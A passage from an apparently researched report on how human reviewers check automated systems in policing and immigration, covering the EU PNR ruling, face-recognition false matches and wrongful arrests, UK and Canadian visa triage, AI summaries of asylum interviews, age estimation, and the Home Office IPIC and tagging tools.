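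The Court upheld the directive all the same, and it did so by leaning on the reviewer. Given so many false positives, it held, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. It then set out what a proper check involves:

- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check for discriminatory results.
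- The unit may not pass a hit on unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion.
- The unit must keep records of the processing, including the human review.
- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer.
- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Once there, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

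The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, partly because nobody might be able to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger. Reviewers need to know the reason for a match to check it, for example by finding out whether a payment card really belongs to a trafficker.

### No limit on false matches

The judgment sets no maximum for false hits. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that if "some margin of error" can mean more than 80%, there is no real limit on how bad the software may be, provided somebody reviews its output. EDRi also faults the Court for ignoring confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to believe what one already suspects. The Groningen study makes a similar complaint about automation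 bias and finds no guidance on how to make the human check effective.

A fixed limit on the error rate would have been hard to choose. Thönnes (2022) points out in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that a high error rate is almost mathematically certain because terrorists are so rare among air passengers. A cap of 50%, for example, would have closed the system down, which is more or less what Thönnes wanted. The Court did require units to revise their criteria regularly to reduce false positives. A false hit that a clerk deletes after comparing two birth dates also harms the passenger much less than an arrest would.

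Thönnes has a stronger point about the review criteria. The Court told member states to write them but gave no example, and he doubts that any criteria could make up for so many false hits. He seems too pessimistic about hits on a name, since a passport number can prove that two people are different. But when a passenger is flagged for a travel pattern, such as buying a late ticket by an odd route with no luggage, the reviewer has no mistaken identity to discover. The reviewer has to judge whether the pattern amounts to suspicion, and two reasonable reviewers could disagree about every such file.

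### Why the top candidate looks right

Police often have a picture of a suspect but no name. In retrospective face recognition, an investigator sends the picture, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell, to a trained operator, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition*. The operator compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says the database holds over 16.5 million facial records and the face recognition system lists the most similar ones. The operator then decides whether anyone on this candidate list is the person in the picture.

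Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful observer. Then 16.5 million photographs include about 16 such strangers, and the software is built to find them. If the suspect has never been in custody, the top result will be a lookalike. A strict threshold might leave the list empty, but it would also exclude some true matches.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive results from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2%. Operators may have overlooked some suspects in the other searches, but in many of them the suspect was presumably not in the database. Operators therefore need to be comfortable repeatedly rejecting every face on the list, including some that look like fairly good matches.

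A resemblance is also weaker evidence when a face search produced the suspect. If software picked a man out of millions because he looks like the burglar on the CCTV, an officer who compares the two pictures and finds them similar has learned very little, because that similarity is why the man is a suspect. The likeness would be new evidence against him if an informant had named him first.

### How well people match faces

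People are worse at recognising strangers than friends, whom they recognise easily even in bad photographs, but they tend to assume they are equally good at both. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. When the photograph showed somebody else, the officers accepted it 14% of the time. They did no better than students on a similar test. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job.

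At that rate, reviewers would accept 14 of the airport's 100 false matches. Candidate lists are even harder to judge, because the software has already removed the faces that are easy to reject. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants were wrong about more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did about as well as students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate. Choosing the right people and training them can therefore improve accuracy a great deal, but practice alone seems to help little.

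None of those results shows what happens when the reviewer already knows the system's answer. Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann found in an experiment that people matched faces less accurately when a label on the screen gave the wrong answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin examined how this happens by asking several hundred volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier verdict, which they believed came from a computer or another person, and others saw none. Volunteers who saw a verdict shifted their ratings towards it, and its supposed source made no difference.

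The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the amount of similarity they needed before calling two faces a match had changed. Such a change does harm when most matches are false. Suppose the word "match" on the screen makes the airport's reviewer slightly readier to agree, so that she now rejects only 2% of true matches but also only 80% of false ones. She then confirms about 19 true matches and 20 false ones. She can tell faces apart as well as ever, but fewer than half of her confirmations are right, compared with 64% before. The AI Act's two-person rule calls for separate checks to avoid this effect.

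These were laboratory tasks, so wrong answers had no legal consequences. An investigator on a real case can take longer, ask for a better image and, most importantly, consider evidence other than faces.

### The police case: a lead, not evidence

The police reply that nobody should rely on the face alone. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who speaks for British police on the national database, as saying that the technology provides "investigative leads, not evidence". She said investigators must make further checks before they act. The Home Office similarly says that in its planned national matching service, trained operators will make their own decisions about the system's suggestions, and an investigating officer will then follow the normal process. For live cameras, the UK government's *Police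 use of facial recognition factsheet* says that an officer needs both reasonable grounds to think the person has committed an offence and a justification for arrest.

The airport's reviewer confirmed 18 true matches and 10 false ones. An investigator could then find out where each person was at the relevant time. If this clears nine in ten of the people falsely matched and, by mistake, 5% of those correctly matched, about 17 true matches and one false one remain. Together, the two imperfect checks would raise the share of matches that are correct from 16% to about 94%.

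A second check on a face match is useful only if it can contradict the match. Phone records, fingerprints or a shift rota can do that because they don't depend on the suspect's appearance. Showing the candidate's photograph to a witness is a much weaker check. The software has found someone who looks very similar to the person the witness remembers, so the witness may well pick him whether or not he committed the crime.

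The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, accepts much of the case for retrospective face recognition. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which accompanied its November 2026 report on the technology, calls it a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use it appropriately. One benefit is that forces have less need to publish pictures of suspects and ask the public for names.

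### What the inspectors found

The inspection came about because the National Physical Laboratory found in 2024 that the national database's algorithm produced more false positives for some demographic groups. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says that the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from this bias, but that the government had asked for an inspection anyway. The safeguard was therefore the people who check the matches, and the inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026.

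HMICFRS found that experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a possible match, but some less experienced ones didn't always. LBC reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action as a result. Big Brother Watch says some officers treated the system's scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries.

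Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that roughly a third of surveyed officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirements for identification evidence, which it does not. It also cites a Home Office survey of database users, in which nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered that survey, and the respondents may not be typical.

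The records are too poor to tell how often any of this led to harm. Forces make more than 300,000 searches a year but generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their results. They are supposed to audit 1% of their records. LBC gives the returns, which add up to 43 forces:

| Audit position | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |
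| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not open the database | 2 |

Big Brother Watch adds that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so someone could become a suspect with no written record of why. The missing records would also make it hard for a defence lawyer to find out that the case began with a search, or where the client ranked on the candidate list.

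After the laboratory's findings, the police raised the match threshold, and both false positives and successful matches fell. Chief constables heard about the change in November 2024, and later that month the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered the threshold again after officers complained that they were getting fewer leads. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a lower threshold finds more offenders and a good operator can reject the extra false matches. But it also creates more work for reviewers, who, as the inspectors later found, didn't always know how much weight to give a match. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

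HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate said every force should have a policy by the middle of 2027, and guidance on face recognition should become part of the national training for investigators. By the end of 2027, police chiefs should decide what information forces must keep about their searches, and the government should set up independent oversight.

### When the check fails

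Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. An analyst had run a still from the shop's camera through a state photograph database, and an old driving licence picture of Williams came up ninth on the candidate list. The analyst chose it as the best match. A detective put the picture in a photo line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video.

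The software, the analyst and the contractor had in turn matched Williams to the man on the video by appearance alone, although the case formally had a trained reviewer and a corroborating witness. Nobody had asked where Williams was that day. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. As in the Williams case, a face recognition search had produced the suspect's photograph, but this time the victim picked it from a line-up. When Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result or on a line-up that came straight from one. The police already had a rule that a match was only a lead, and the settlement added that picking a lookalike from such a line-up doesn't corroborate the match.

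By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition matches. In Britain, Big Brother Watch names Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in north-west London, whose case went to court. These are very few compared with 300,000 searches a year, but they are only the cases that came to light. A wrongly arrested person is counted only if they learn that software was involved and then prove that it was wrong. Someone who had no alibi, or who pleaded guilty to get home sooner, wouldn't be counted.

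### Mobile Fortify

American immigration officers match faces in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs a person's face and sends the image to Customs and Border Protection, whose systems compare it with millions of government records. The officer gets back possible matches with names and dates of birth, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that the app has been used more than 100,000 times. Officials say the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, but they gave no figures. Their claim is plausible because a correct match can clear someone on the spot.

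The official position resembles the British one. In La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, the Department of Homeland Security says that officers must confirm each result through established procedures and additional information, and that the output is not the sole or main basis for enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the department's classification of the app as "high-impact", the federal label for tools whose output is a principal basis for a decision.

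Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, gave the news site 404 Media a very different account in October 2025, saying ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. Thompson opposes the policy, and his account doesn't show what most officers do. If his account is accurate, the policy reverses how verification should work, because a birth certificate is the kind of independent evidence that should overrule a match to a lookalike.

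In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE's facial recognition app had returned two different names for the same detained woman, so at least one must have been wrong. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union argues in Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό* that ICE uses the technology in the conditions that produce the most false matches, such as bad light or people turning away from the camera. According to the same article, a lawsuit in Illinois describes agents apparently photographing or scanning American citizens without their consent, and Democrats in Congress introduced a bill in January to ban the app except at ports of entry.

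ICE is now extending the technology to local police who work under its authority (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). The local version searches more than 250 million records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. At one lookalike per million people, a collection of that size would contain about 250 lookalikes for every face.

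The local officer has little part in checking a match. The app replies with a text message containing either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code the officer can use to get more information from the agency. If the officer receives only this message, the officer has no second photograph to compare with the person. Someone at ICE who has never seen the person would have to do any real verification after the officer passes on the code.

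## Sorting cases and preparing evidence before an official looks

A local police officer who uses ICE's app has to rely on the agency's text message. Officials who decide visa and asylum cases see far more information, but software may already have determined how long they will spend on a file or which version of the evidence they read first. The software can therefore change an outcome without recommending one.

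Two people could submit identical visa applications, each with a skilfully forged bank statement, and get different decisions. An officer with nine minutes for the file might see nothing wrong and grant the visa, while an officer with eighteen minutes and instructions to ring the bank might refuse it. Both decisions would be reasonable given what each officer found. A longer examination can also lead an officer to refuse an honest applicant, because it turns up innocent oddities, such as a large deposit from an uncle.

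### Red, amber and green

From 2015 the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with software called the Streaming Tool. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) explains that the software used data including nationality to give the deciding officer a red, amber or green risk rating for each application. One manager later told Neal's inspectors that under this system "red was refuse and green was issue". Inspectors had warned in 2017 that the Streaming Tool might in practice become a decision-making tool.

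The ratings could also reinforce themselves, as the ETIAS risk indicators might. Suppose that 10 of every 100 applicants from each of two countries don't qualify for a visa. The tool rates the first country red because officers refused many of its citizens in the past, and it rates the second green. Officers examine applicants from the first country closely and catch nine of the ten who don't qualify, but they look only briefly at applicants from the second and catch three. If the next ratings draw on these refusals, the first country will appear three times as risky as the second. Every refusal was correct, but a refusal rate depends partly on how closely officers look.

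In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by race and contained feedback loops of this kind. The Home Office suspended it that August, before any court had ruled on either claim.

### Two queues for visit visas

Staff then sorted visit visa applications by hand, using four questions. They asked whether the applicant had travelled to certain countries before, whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's yearly income, whether the applicant or whoever was paying had worked for the past two years, and whether the stay would be shorter than a month. Three "yes" answers made the application "non-complex". In November 2021 the Home Office partly automated the sorting with a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

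Non-complex applications go to junior officers, who can grant the visa or refer the application to a more senior officer. Complex ones go straight to more senior officers, who can also refuse. Nationality still matters, because a minister has authorised closer examination of people from listed countries. A country can be listed because many of its citizens claimed asylum in Britain, or because officers refused many of them for false documents or deception. A narrower version of the old feedback loop therefore remains, since officers who check more documents from one country will find more forgeries among them.

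Neal's inspectors found 41 risk profiles that sent applications straight to the complex queue. All combined nationality with other facts. The justification for one was that about 6% of the applicants who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not specify any particular check, and the inspectors struggled to see how it would reduce the risk. The Home Office replied that examination by a senior officer was itself extra scrutiny. Sorting has helped staff find fraud. In one week, staff in Croydon identified 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for further checks.

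The inspectors examined 100 applications and judged that CARS had routed 96 correctly. Of the other four, they thought officers should later have moved three to the complex queue, and one was in the wrong queue from the start. This shows that the system mostly followed its own rules, but not whether those rules pick out the applications that need a closer look.

The inspectors read the case notes to see whether the route had influenced the decision. In 81% of cases they were completely satisfied that it had not. In the other 19%, the officer had written that they took the route into account. Staff said this was a standard line, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an officer of the right grade had decided the case. Both explanations are believable, so the 19% is weak evidence that the route influenced decisions. The 81% is also weak evidence that it did not, because an officer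 who grew suspicious on seeing the word "complex" would be unlikely to write that down and might not even notice it.

The queues plainly affected how long people waited. These are the figures for applications that arrived on 1 November 2022:

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 30% |

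They also affected how much attention each file got. Junior officers had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day, and senior officers had a target of 25. In a 7.5-hour day, those targets allowed nine to eleven minutes for a non-complex file and 18 minutes for a complex one.

Files that junior officers passed to someone more senior did not count towards their targets. On the November figures, junior officers passed up about one file in seven, so an officer who worked through 50 would get credit for about 43. The easiest way to make up the difference was to grant a doubtful application. Managers said they cared more about quality than quantity and adjusted targets for staff who struggled, but officers said their monthly conversations with managers concentrated on quantity.

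The clerks who entered applications also affected how they were sorted. They had targets of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one said they looked for "trigger words" instead of reading. A team leader in Liverpool had told clerks to leave out declared income from investments, friends or family. An applicant who lived on investments could therefore look too poor for the trip, and the officer who received the file as complex might not know why.

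The inspection's figures may no longer describe CARS, because it took place in the winter of 2022–23, when managers were already considering nine more attributes for the system and wanted to make bolder use of it. The law has also changed. As of February 2026, the Home Office may let software alone decide visa applications if it provides the required safeguards. Britain has also introduced an electronic travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, and it grants many of these automatically.

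### Canada approves part of the application automatically

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) divides a visitor visa decision into two parts. Eligibility is whether the applicant meets the conditions for a visit, such as having enough money and being likely to leave. Admissibility covers matters such as security and criminal records. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that software approves the eligibility of routine applications from overseas, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it.

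The department began doing this in 2018 with applications from China and India, and extended it to all other countries in January 2022. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), staff could assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster with the system.

The remaining applications go to officers for a full assessment. According to Bellissimo Law Group's brief to the Canadian parliament, the sorting starts with rules written by experienced officers, which remove the complex cases. A model trained on past applications then sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity.

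*Is This Not Enough?*, a University of Toronto study by Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), adds that the model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. Outside reviewers suggested trying more complicated models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

The department's tools differ in what they show the officer. Das and colleagues report that officers handling visitor visas don't learn the sorting rules or see the system's analysis. Officers handling work permits get a spreadsheet that includes the sorting result. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the department relies on training to keep that result from swaying them, and on a manual stating that the groups give no guidance about risk.

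Hiding the analysis from officers seems the stronger protection, but it can't be complete, because an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the software did not find the application routine. The department evidently recognises this, since IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026) mentions teaching officers that the lack of an automatic approval doesn't mean they should refuse.

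IRCC sends a share of the automatically approved applications for full human review, which can show whether the software approves people it shouldn't. But to find out whether officers treat an application more harshly because it arrived without an approval, the department would have to compare similar applications that reached officers in different ways.

### Applicants who can't tell how they were sorted

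Das and colleagues compared the department's published assessment of the visitor visa system with posts on five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. The department described the system as easy to interpret and explain. On the forums, applicants tried to work out from one another's results how much money was enough, whether owning property helped, and whether an American visa would speed things up.

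In one post, someone described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the layover, and the officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient. Neither of them could tell whether the sum was too small, whether he should have declared the money for his whole journey, or whether he had been singled out for some other reason.

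Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts concerned visitor visas specifically, and people whose applications went smoothly have less reason to post. The posts can't show that the sorting was unfair, but they do show people guessing at the criteria. Das and colleagues point out that such guesses may lead later applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to check.

The department replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. Jagannathan put this to immigration lawyers in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Yameena Ansari said that applicants cannot formally challenge how the software classified them, and that the records they can obtain don't simply note whether the software played a part. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence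 application. She believes officers look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high-risk, though in thousands of cases she has seen such language in officers' notes only a handful of times.

Written reasons help an applicant who got a fact wrong. They help less if the sorting mattered most, because an officer who looked harder at a file and found a weak point will cite that point rather than the sorting. The reason may be sound, although the same weakness would have gone unnoticed in a file checked less closely.

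### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's asylum tools work on the evidence itself. One condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries that claimants have left, by searching the department's policy notes. Both write new text. The Home Office tested them in 2024, with these results from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025):

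| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the tool / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 | 39 |
| Users' doubts | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in its accuracy |

Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

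That is less reassuring than it sounds, because specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore tested decisions made with summaries that had passed this check. The 23% who lacked full confidence were about six people, and they were judging only the summaries that remained.

Caseworkers reviewed transcripts 32% faster with a summary, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72, even though they must still read all the evidence. The summary might have helped them read faster by telling them what the claim was about or reminding them of a case they had read the week before. They might also have skimmed pages that the summary made look unimportant. Only skimming would be a problem, but the trial did not distinguish between these explanations.

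All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Specialists now check only a sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that, from April to July 2026, 22% of 203 summaries failed a first assessment and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there. The Home Office has not explained what counts as a failure, so these figures may not be comparable with the trial's 9%.

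The sample covered about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. If the 30 failures at the second stage were the only real ones, about 15% of the sample was unfit for use. If the sample was typical and the failure rate was between 15% and 22%, about 10,000 to 15,000 faulty summaries would have reached caseworkers in four months. A minister confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped.

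Open Rights Group also found that the Home Office made 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month after April 2026 than a year earlier, and that the wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures count against any claim that the tools have already sped up the system as a whole, but they don't show that the tools slowed it down, because staffing, policy and the mix of claims may also have changed.

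In October a Home Office spokesperson said that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and promised updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the chief inspector of borders has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

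### What a summary leaves out

A reader has a fair chance of noticing a false statement in a summary, because it may contradict something else or be surprising enough to look up. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page signals them. The only reliable way to find an omission is to read the whole transcript carefully, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

Suppose a woman says on page 12 of her interview that police searched her brother's house, and on page 41 that a neighbour saw an officer carrying her photograph. The summary includes the search but leaves out the photograph. Although every sentence in it is true, the caseworker may conclude that the police were interested only in her brother and refuse her claim.

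The caseworker may well read page 41 too, but by then they will already have an impression of the claim and could easily overlook a remark about a neighbour. References to the transcript, which the trial version lacked, would help the caseworker check what the summary contains, but none would lead to the photograph. Open Rights Group (2026) argues more generally that these tools shape what the caseworker sees, and that requiring a person to sign the decision does not address this.

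The claimant would be the best person to spot the gap. But Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary. The Home Office doesn't tell them it has used one. Three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that not telling claimants is probably unlawful.

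An appeal gives the woman another chance, since her lawyer can show the photograph to a judge. But immigration judges may also use an AI tool to outline cases and summarise bundles of evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis, but summary and analysis are hard to separate because choosing which facts to include involves judging which ones matter.

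Canada says it does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications, although the same 2026 note lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. In March the Toronto Star reported that officials had refused a woman permanent residence after an AI-assisted review invented details of her job. She could recognise the invented details because they were about her own work. If the review had instead left out one of her real duties, the refusal might have looked strict rather than mistaken.

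### Estimating age from a face

Many asylum seekers have no reliable proof of age, and the Home Office disputes some claims to be under 18. At the border, two officials may treat a person as an adult if their appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest that they are significantly over 18. Doubtful cases go to social workers for a fuller assessment. If officials get someone's age wrong, a child may end up in adult accommodation or detention, or an adult may be housed with children.

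The Home Office plans to introduce facial age estimation in 2027, a year later than it hoped when it announced the idea in July 2025. Software would estimate a person's age from a photograph. The government says the software will only assist officials, who will still make the decision.

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation algorithms on millions of photographs. The lowest average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for women and girls than for men and boys.

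An average error of about three years matters a great deal near the age of 18. The following figures are an illustration. They assume that the software is equally likely to guess too high or too low, and that its errors follow the usual bell curve:

| True age | Chance of an estimate of 18 or over | Chance of an estimate of 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | Under 1% |
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
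| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |

If officials treated everyone with an estimated age of 18 or more as an adult, they would misclassify four in ten 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 would protect nearly all children from this error, but it would settle few of the cases that are hard now, because 90% of 20-year-olds would still need another assessment.

Human Rights Watch argues that nobody has shown that the software works for children who have fled their countries, whose faces may show the effects of trauma, hunger and a long journey. If these effects make them look older, the software will be more likely to mistake children for adults, and the table's figures for children will be too low.

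The government's best reply is that officials already judge age by appearance and also make serious mistakes. A second estimate could help, but only if it is wrong about different people. If a boy looks older after months of sleeping outdoors, both the official and the software may judge him to be 22. An unsure official may also shift towards the software's estimate, as the volunteers did when they saw an earlier verdict on a pair of faces.

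### Evidence that advice remained advice

Officials' assurances that a tool did not influence them are poor evidence, since people often don't notice such influence. A test that varies what the tool does while keeping the case the same would be more useful.

The Home Office could test how visa sorting affects decisions by randomly labelling closed applications complex or non-complex and asking senior officers to decide them again. If officers refused 12 of every 100 applications labelled complex and 8 of every 100 labelled non-complex, the label alone would account for four refusals in every 100. A second comparison could vary the time allowed. Using closed applications would avoid affecting real applicants, although officers who knew it was an exercise might take more care than usual.

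To test asylum summaries, specialists could collect transcripts containing an important fact that the summary left out. Some caseworkers would get the transcript and the summary, and others only the transcript. If both groups mentioned the missing fact in their decisions equally often, the summary would not be causing caseworkers to overlook it. The 2024 trial could not test this because the specialists had removed the summaries they found incomplete.

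For age estimation, officials could record their own judgment before they see the software's estimate. As with risk scores, the test would be whether officials then moved towards the software's estimate more readily when it was correct than when it was wrong. Checking this requires people's true ages, which the Home Office would learn only for those who later produced reliable documents, and those people may not be typical of the rest.

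## Design choices that shape the official's judgment

Visa sorting and asylum summaries can influence an official without recommending anything. IPIC, the Home Office system that picks out migrants for enforcement action, makes a recommendation that a caseworker must agree or disagree with on a screen. The information shown and the work each answer takes can affect the caseworker's choice.

Most of what the public knows about this screen comes from heavily redacted training manuals that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) goes through them in detail.

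### Inside IPIC

IPIC has separate rules for separate kinds of work, such as preparing people for removal, detaining them when they report to the authorities, tracing those who have disappeared, and telling the health service or the benefits department about people without status. A manager sets up a working group for one kind of action and assigns caseworkers to it. For removals, a caseworker then works through these steps:

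1. IPIC presents the next file. Filters set the order and can include or exclude particular ages or nationalities, which helps the Home Office to fill a charter flight.
2. The caseworker opens tabs on the person's details, documents, reporting, family, vulnerability, potential for harm and barriers to removal.
3. The caseworker checks the Home Office's main case databases for anything that makes the recommendation inappropriate.
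4. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, rejects it or places it on hold. Accepting needs no reason. Rejecting means picking a reason from a menu, with an optional box for a written explanation. Placing a case on hold also needs a reason.
5. After a rejection, the caseworker must update the other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same action again.
6. The caseworker can change an acceptance for five days and a rejection for 20.

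Accepting also takes work. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that staff must still enter an accepted action in the main casework system before anything happens. The clearest difference comes when the caseworker chooses, because accepting is the only one of the three answers they don't have to justify.

Suppose IPIC recommends removing a man because his record shows no barrier. Another database contains a note that his solicitor has submitted a human rights claim, but nobody has recorded the claim as a barrier. A caseworker who reads the note and is sure what it means will reject the recommendation, and choosing a reason from the menu will hardly slow her down. A caseworker who finds the note ambiguous must investigate, choose a reason and perhaps defend it, or else click "accept". The extra work therefore matters most when the caseworker is in doubt, which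 is when review is most useful.

### The complaint about IPIC

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews electronic tags. The group called the unequal demand for reasons and the unequal time limits "design nudges" that encourage staff to approve recommendations with little scrutiny. It also objected that the manuals list which databases caseworkers should check but not how to weigh what they find. The Home Office's evaluation of IPIC recorded a higher acceptance rate than under the previous way of working. Caseworkers may have become less critical, or IPIC's recommendations may have been better.

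In 2024, when Privacy International was seeking documents about IPIC, the Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant. It also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and has no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

One manual is somewhat at odds with this, because it requires managers who oversee data sharing with other departments to alert the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". A run of rejections may well reveal a faulty rule, and the instruction isn't a target. The Home Office similarly says it requires reasons because they help it find problems in the rules and the data. But Privacy International describes no matching alert for too many acceptances. If a faulty rule picks out the wrong people and busy caseworkers accept every case, nothing in this procedure would alert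 anyone.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint, but the ICO appears not to have published a decision. The ICO's 2024 ruling concerned only which documents the Home Office had to release, so it does not settle the complaint. In that ruling, the ICO accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC involves no profiling, although the Home Office acknowledges in its own data protection assessment that it does. The complaint relies on the old Article 22, so the ICO may have to apply different rules to decisions made before and after the law changed in February 2026.

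### The tagging tool

Caseworkers used the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) to review the monitoring of people on immigration bail who faced deportation and wore GPS ankle tags. The Home Office has to review each person's monitoring every three months. A caseworker entered facts such as missed appointments, uncharged batteries and medical problems, and the tool returned either red, which meant keeping the ankle tag, or green, which meant replacing it with a handheld device that also records the person's location around the clock and requires fingerprint scans several times a day.

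Neither colour meant ending the monitoring, although caseworkers were also supposed to consider that option. The tool drafted the official's reasons as well. Its standard text for a green result included the words "I have decided it is proportionate", but Privacy International found no standard text for taking someone off monitoring altogether. A caseworker who wanted to do that would have had to think of it unprompted and write the justification from scratch.

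The Home Office says it used the EMRT in every case between 22 May and 14 August 2023. In that period it carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The figure would probably have been low without the tool, because the law requires monitoring for this group unless it would be impractical or breach the person's human rights, but the tool's design may also have contributed.

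The Home Office says it stopped using the EMRT in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International doubts that the tool was withdrawn, because a letter the Home Office sent in May 2024 mentions a support tool in one man's review, and the official bail policy of January 2025 still allows for one. The letter is weak evidence because the date of the review is blacked out, so the review may have taken place before the withdrawal.

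### Judging before seeing the answer

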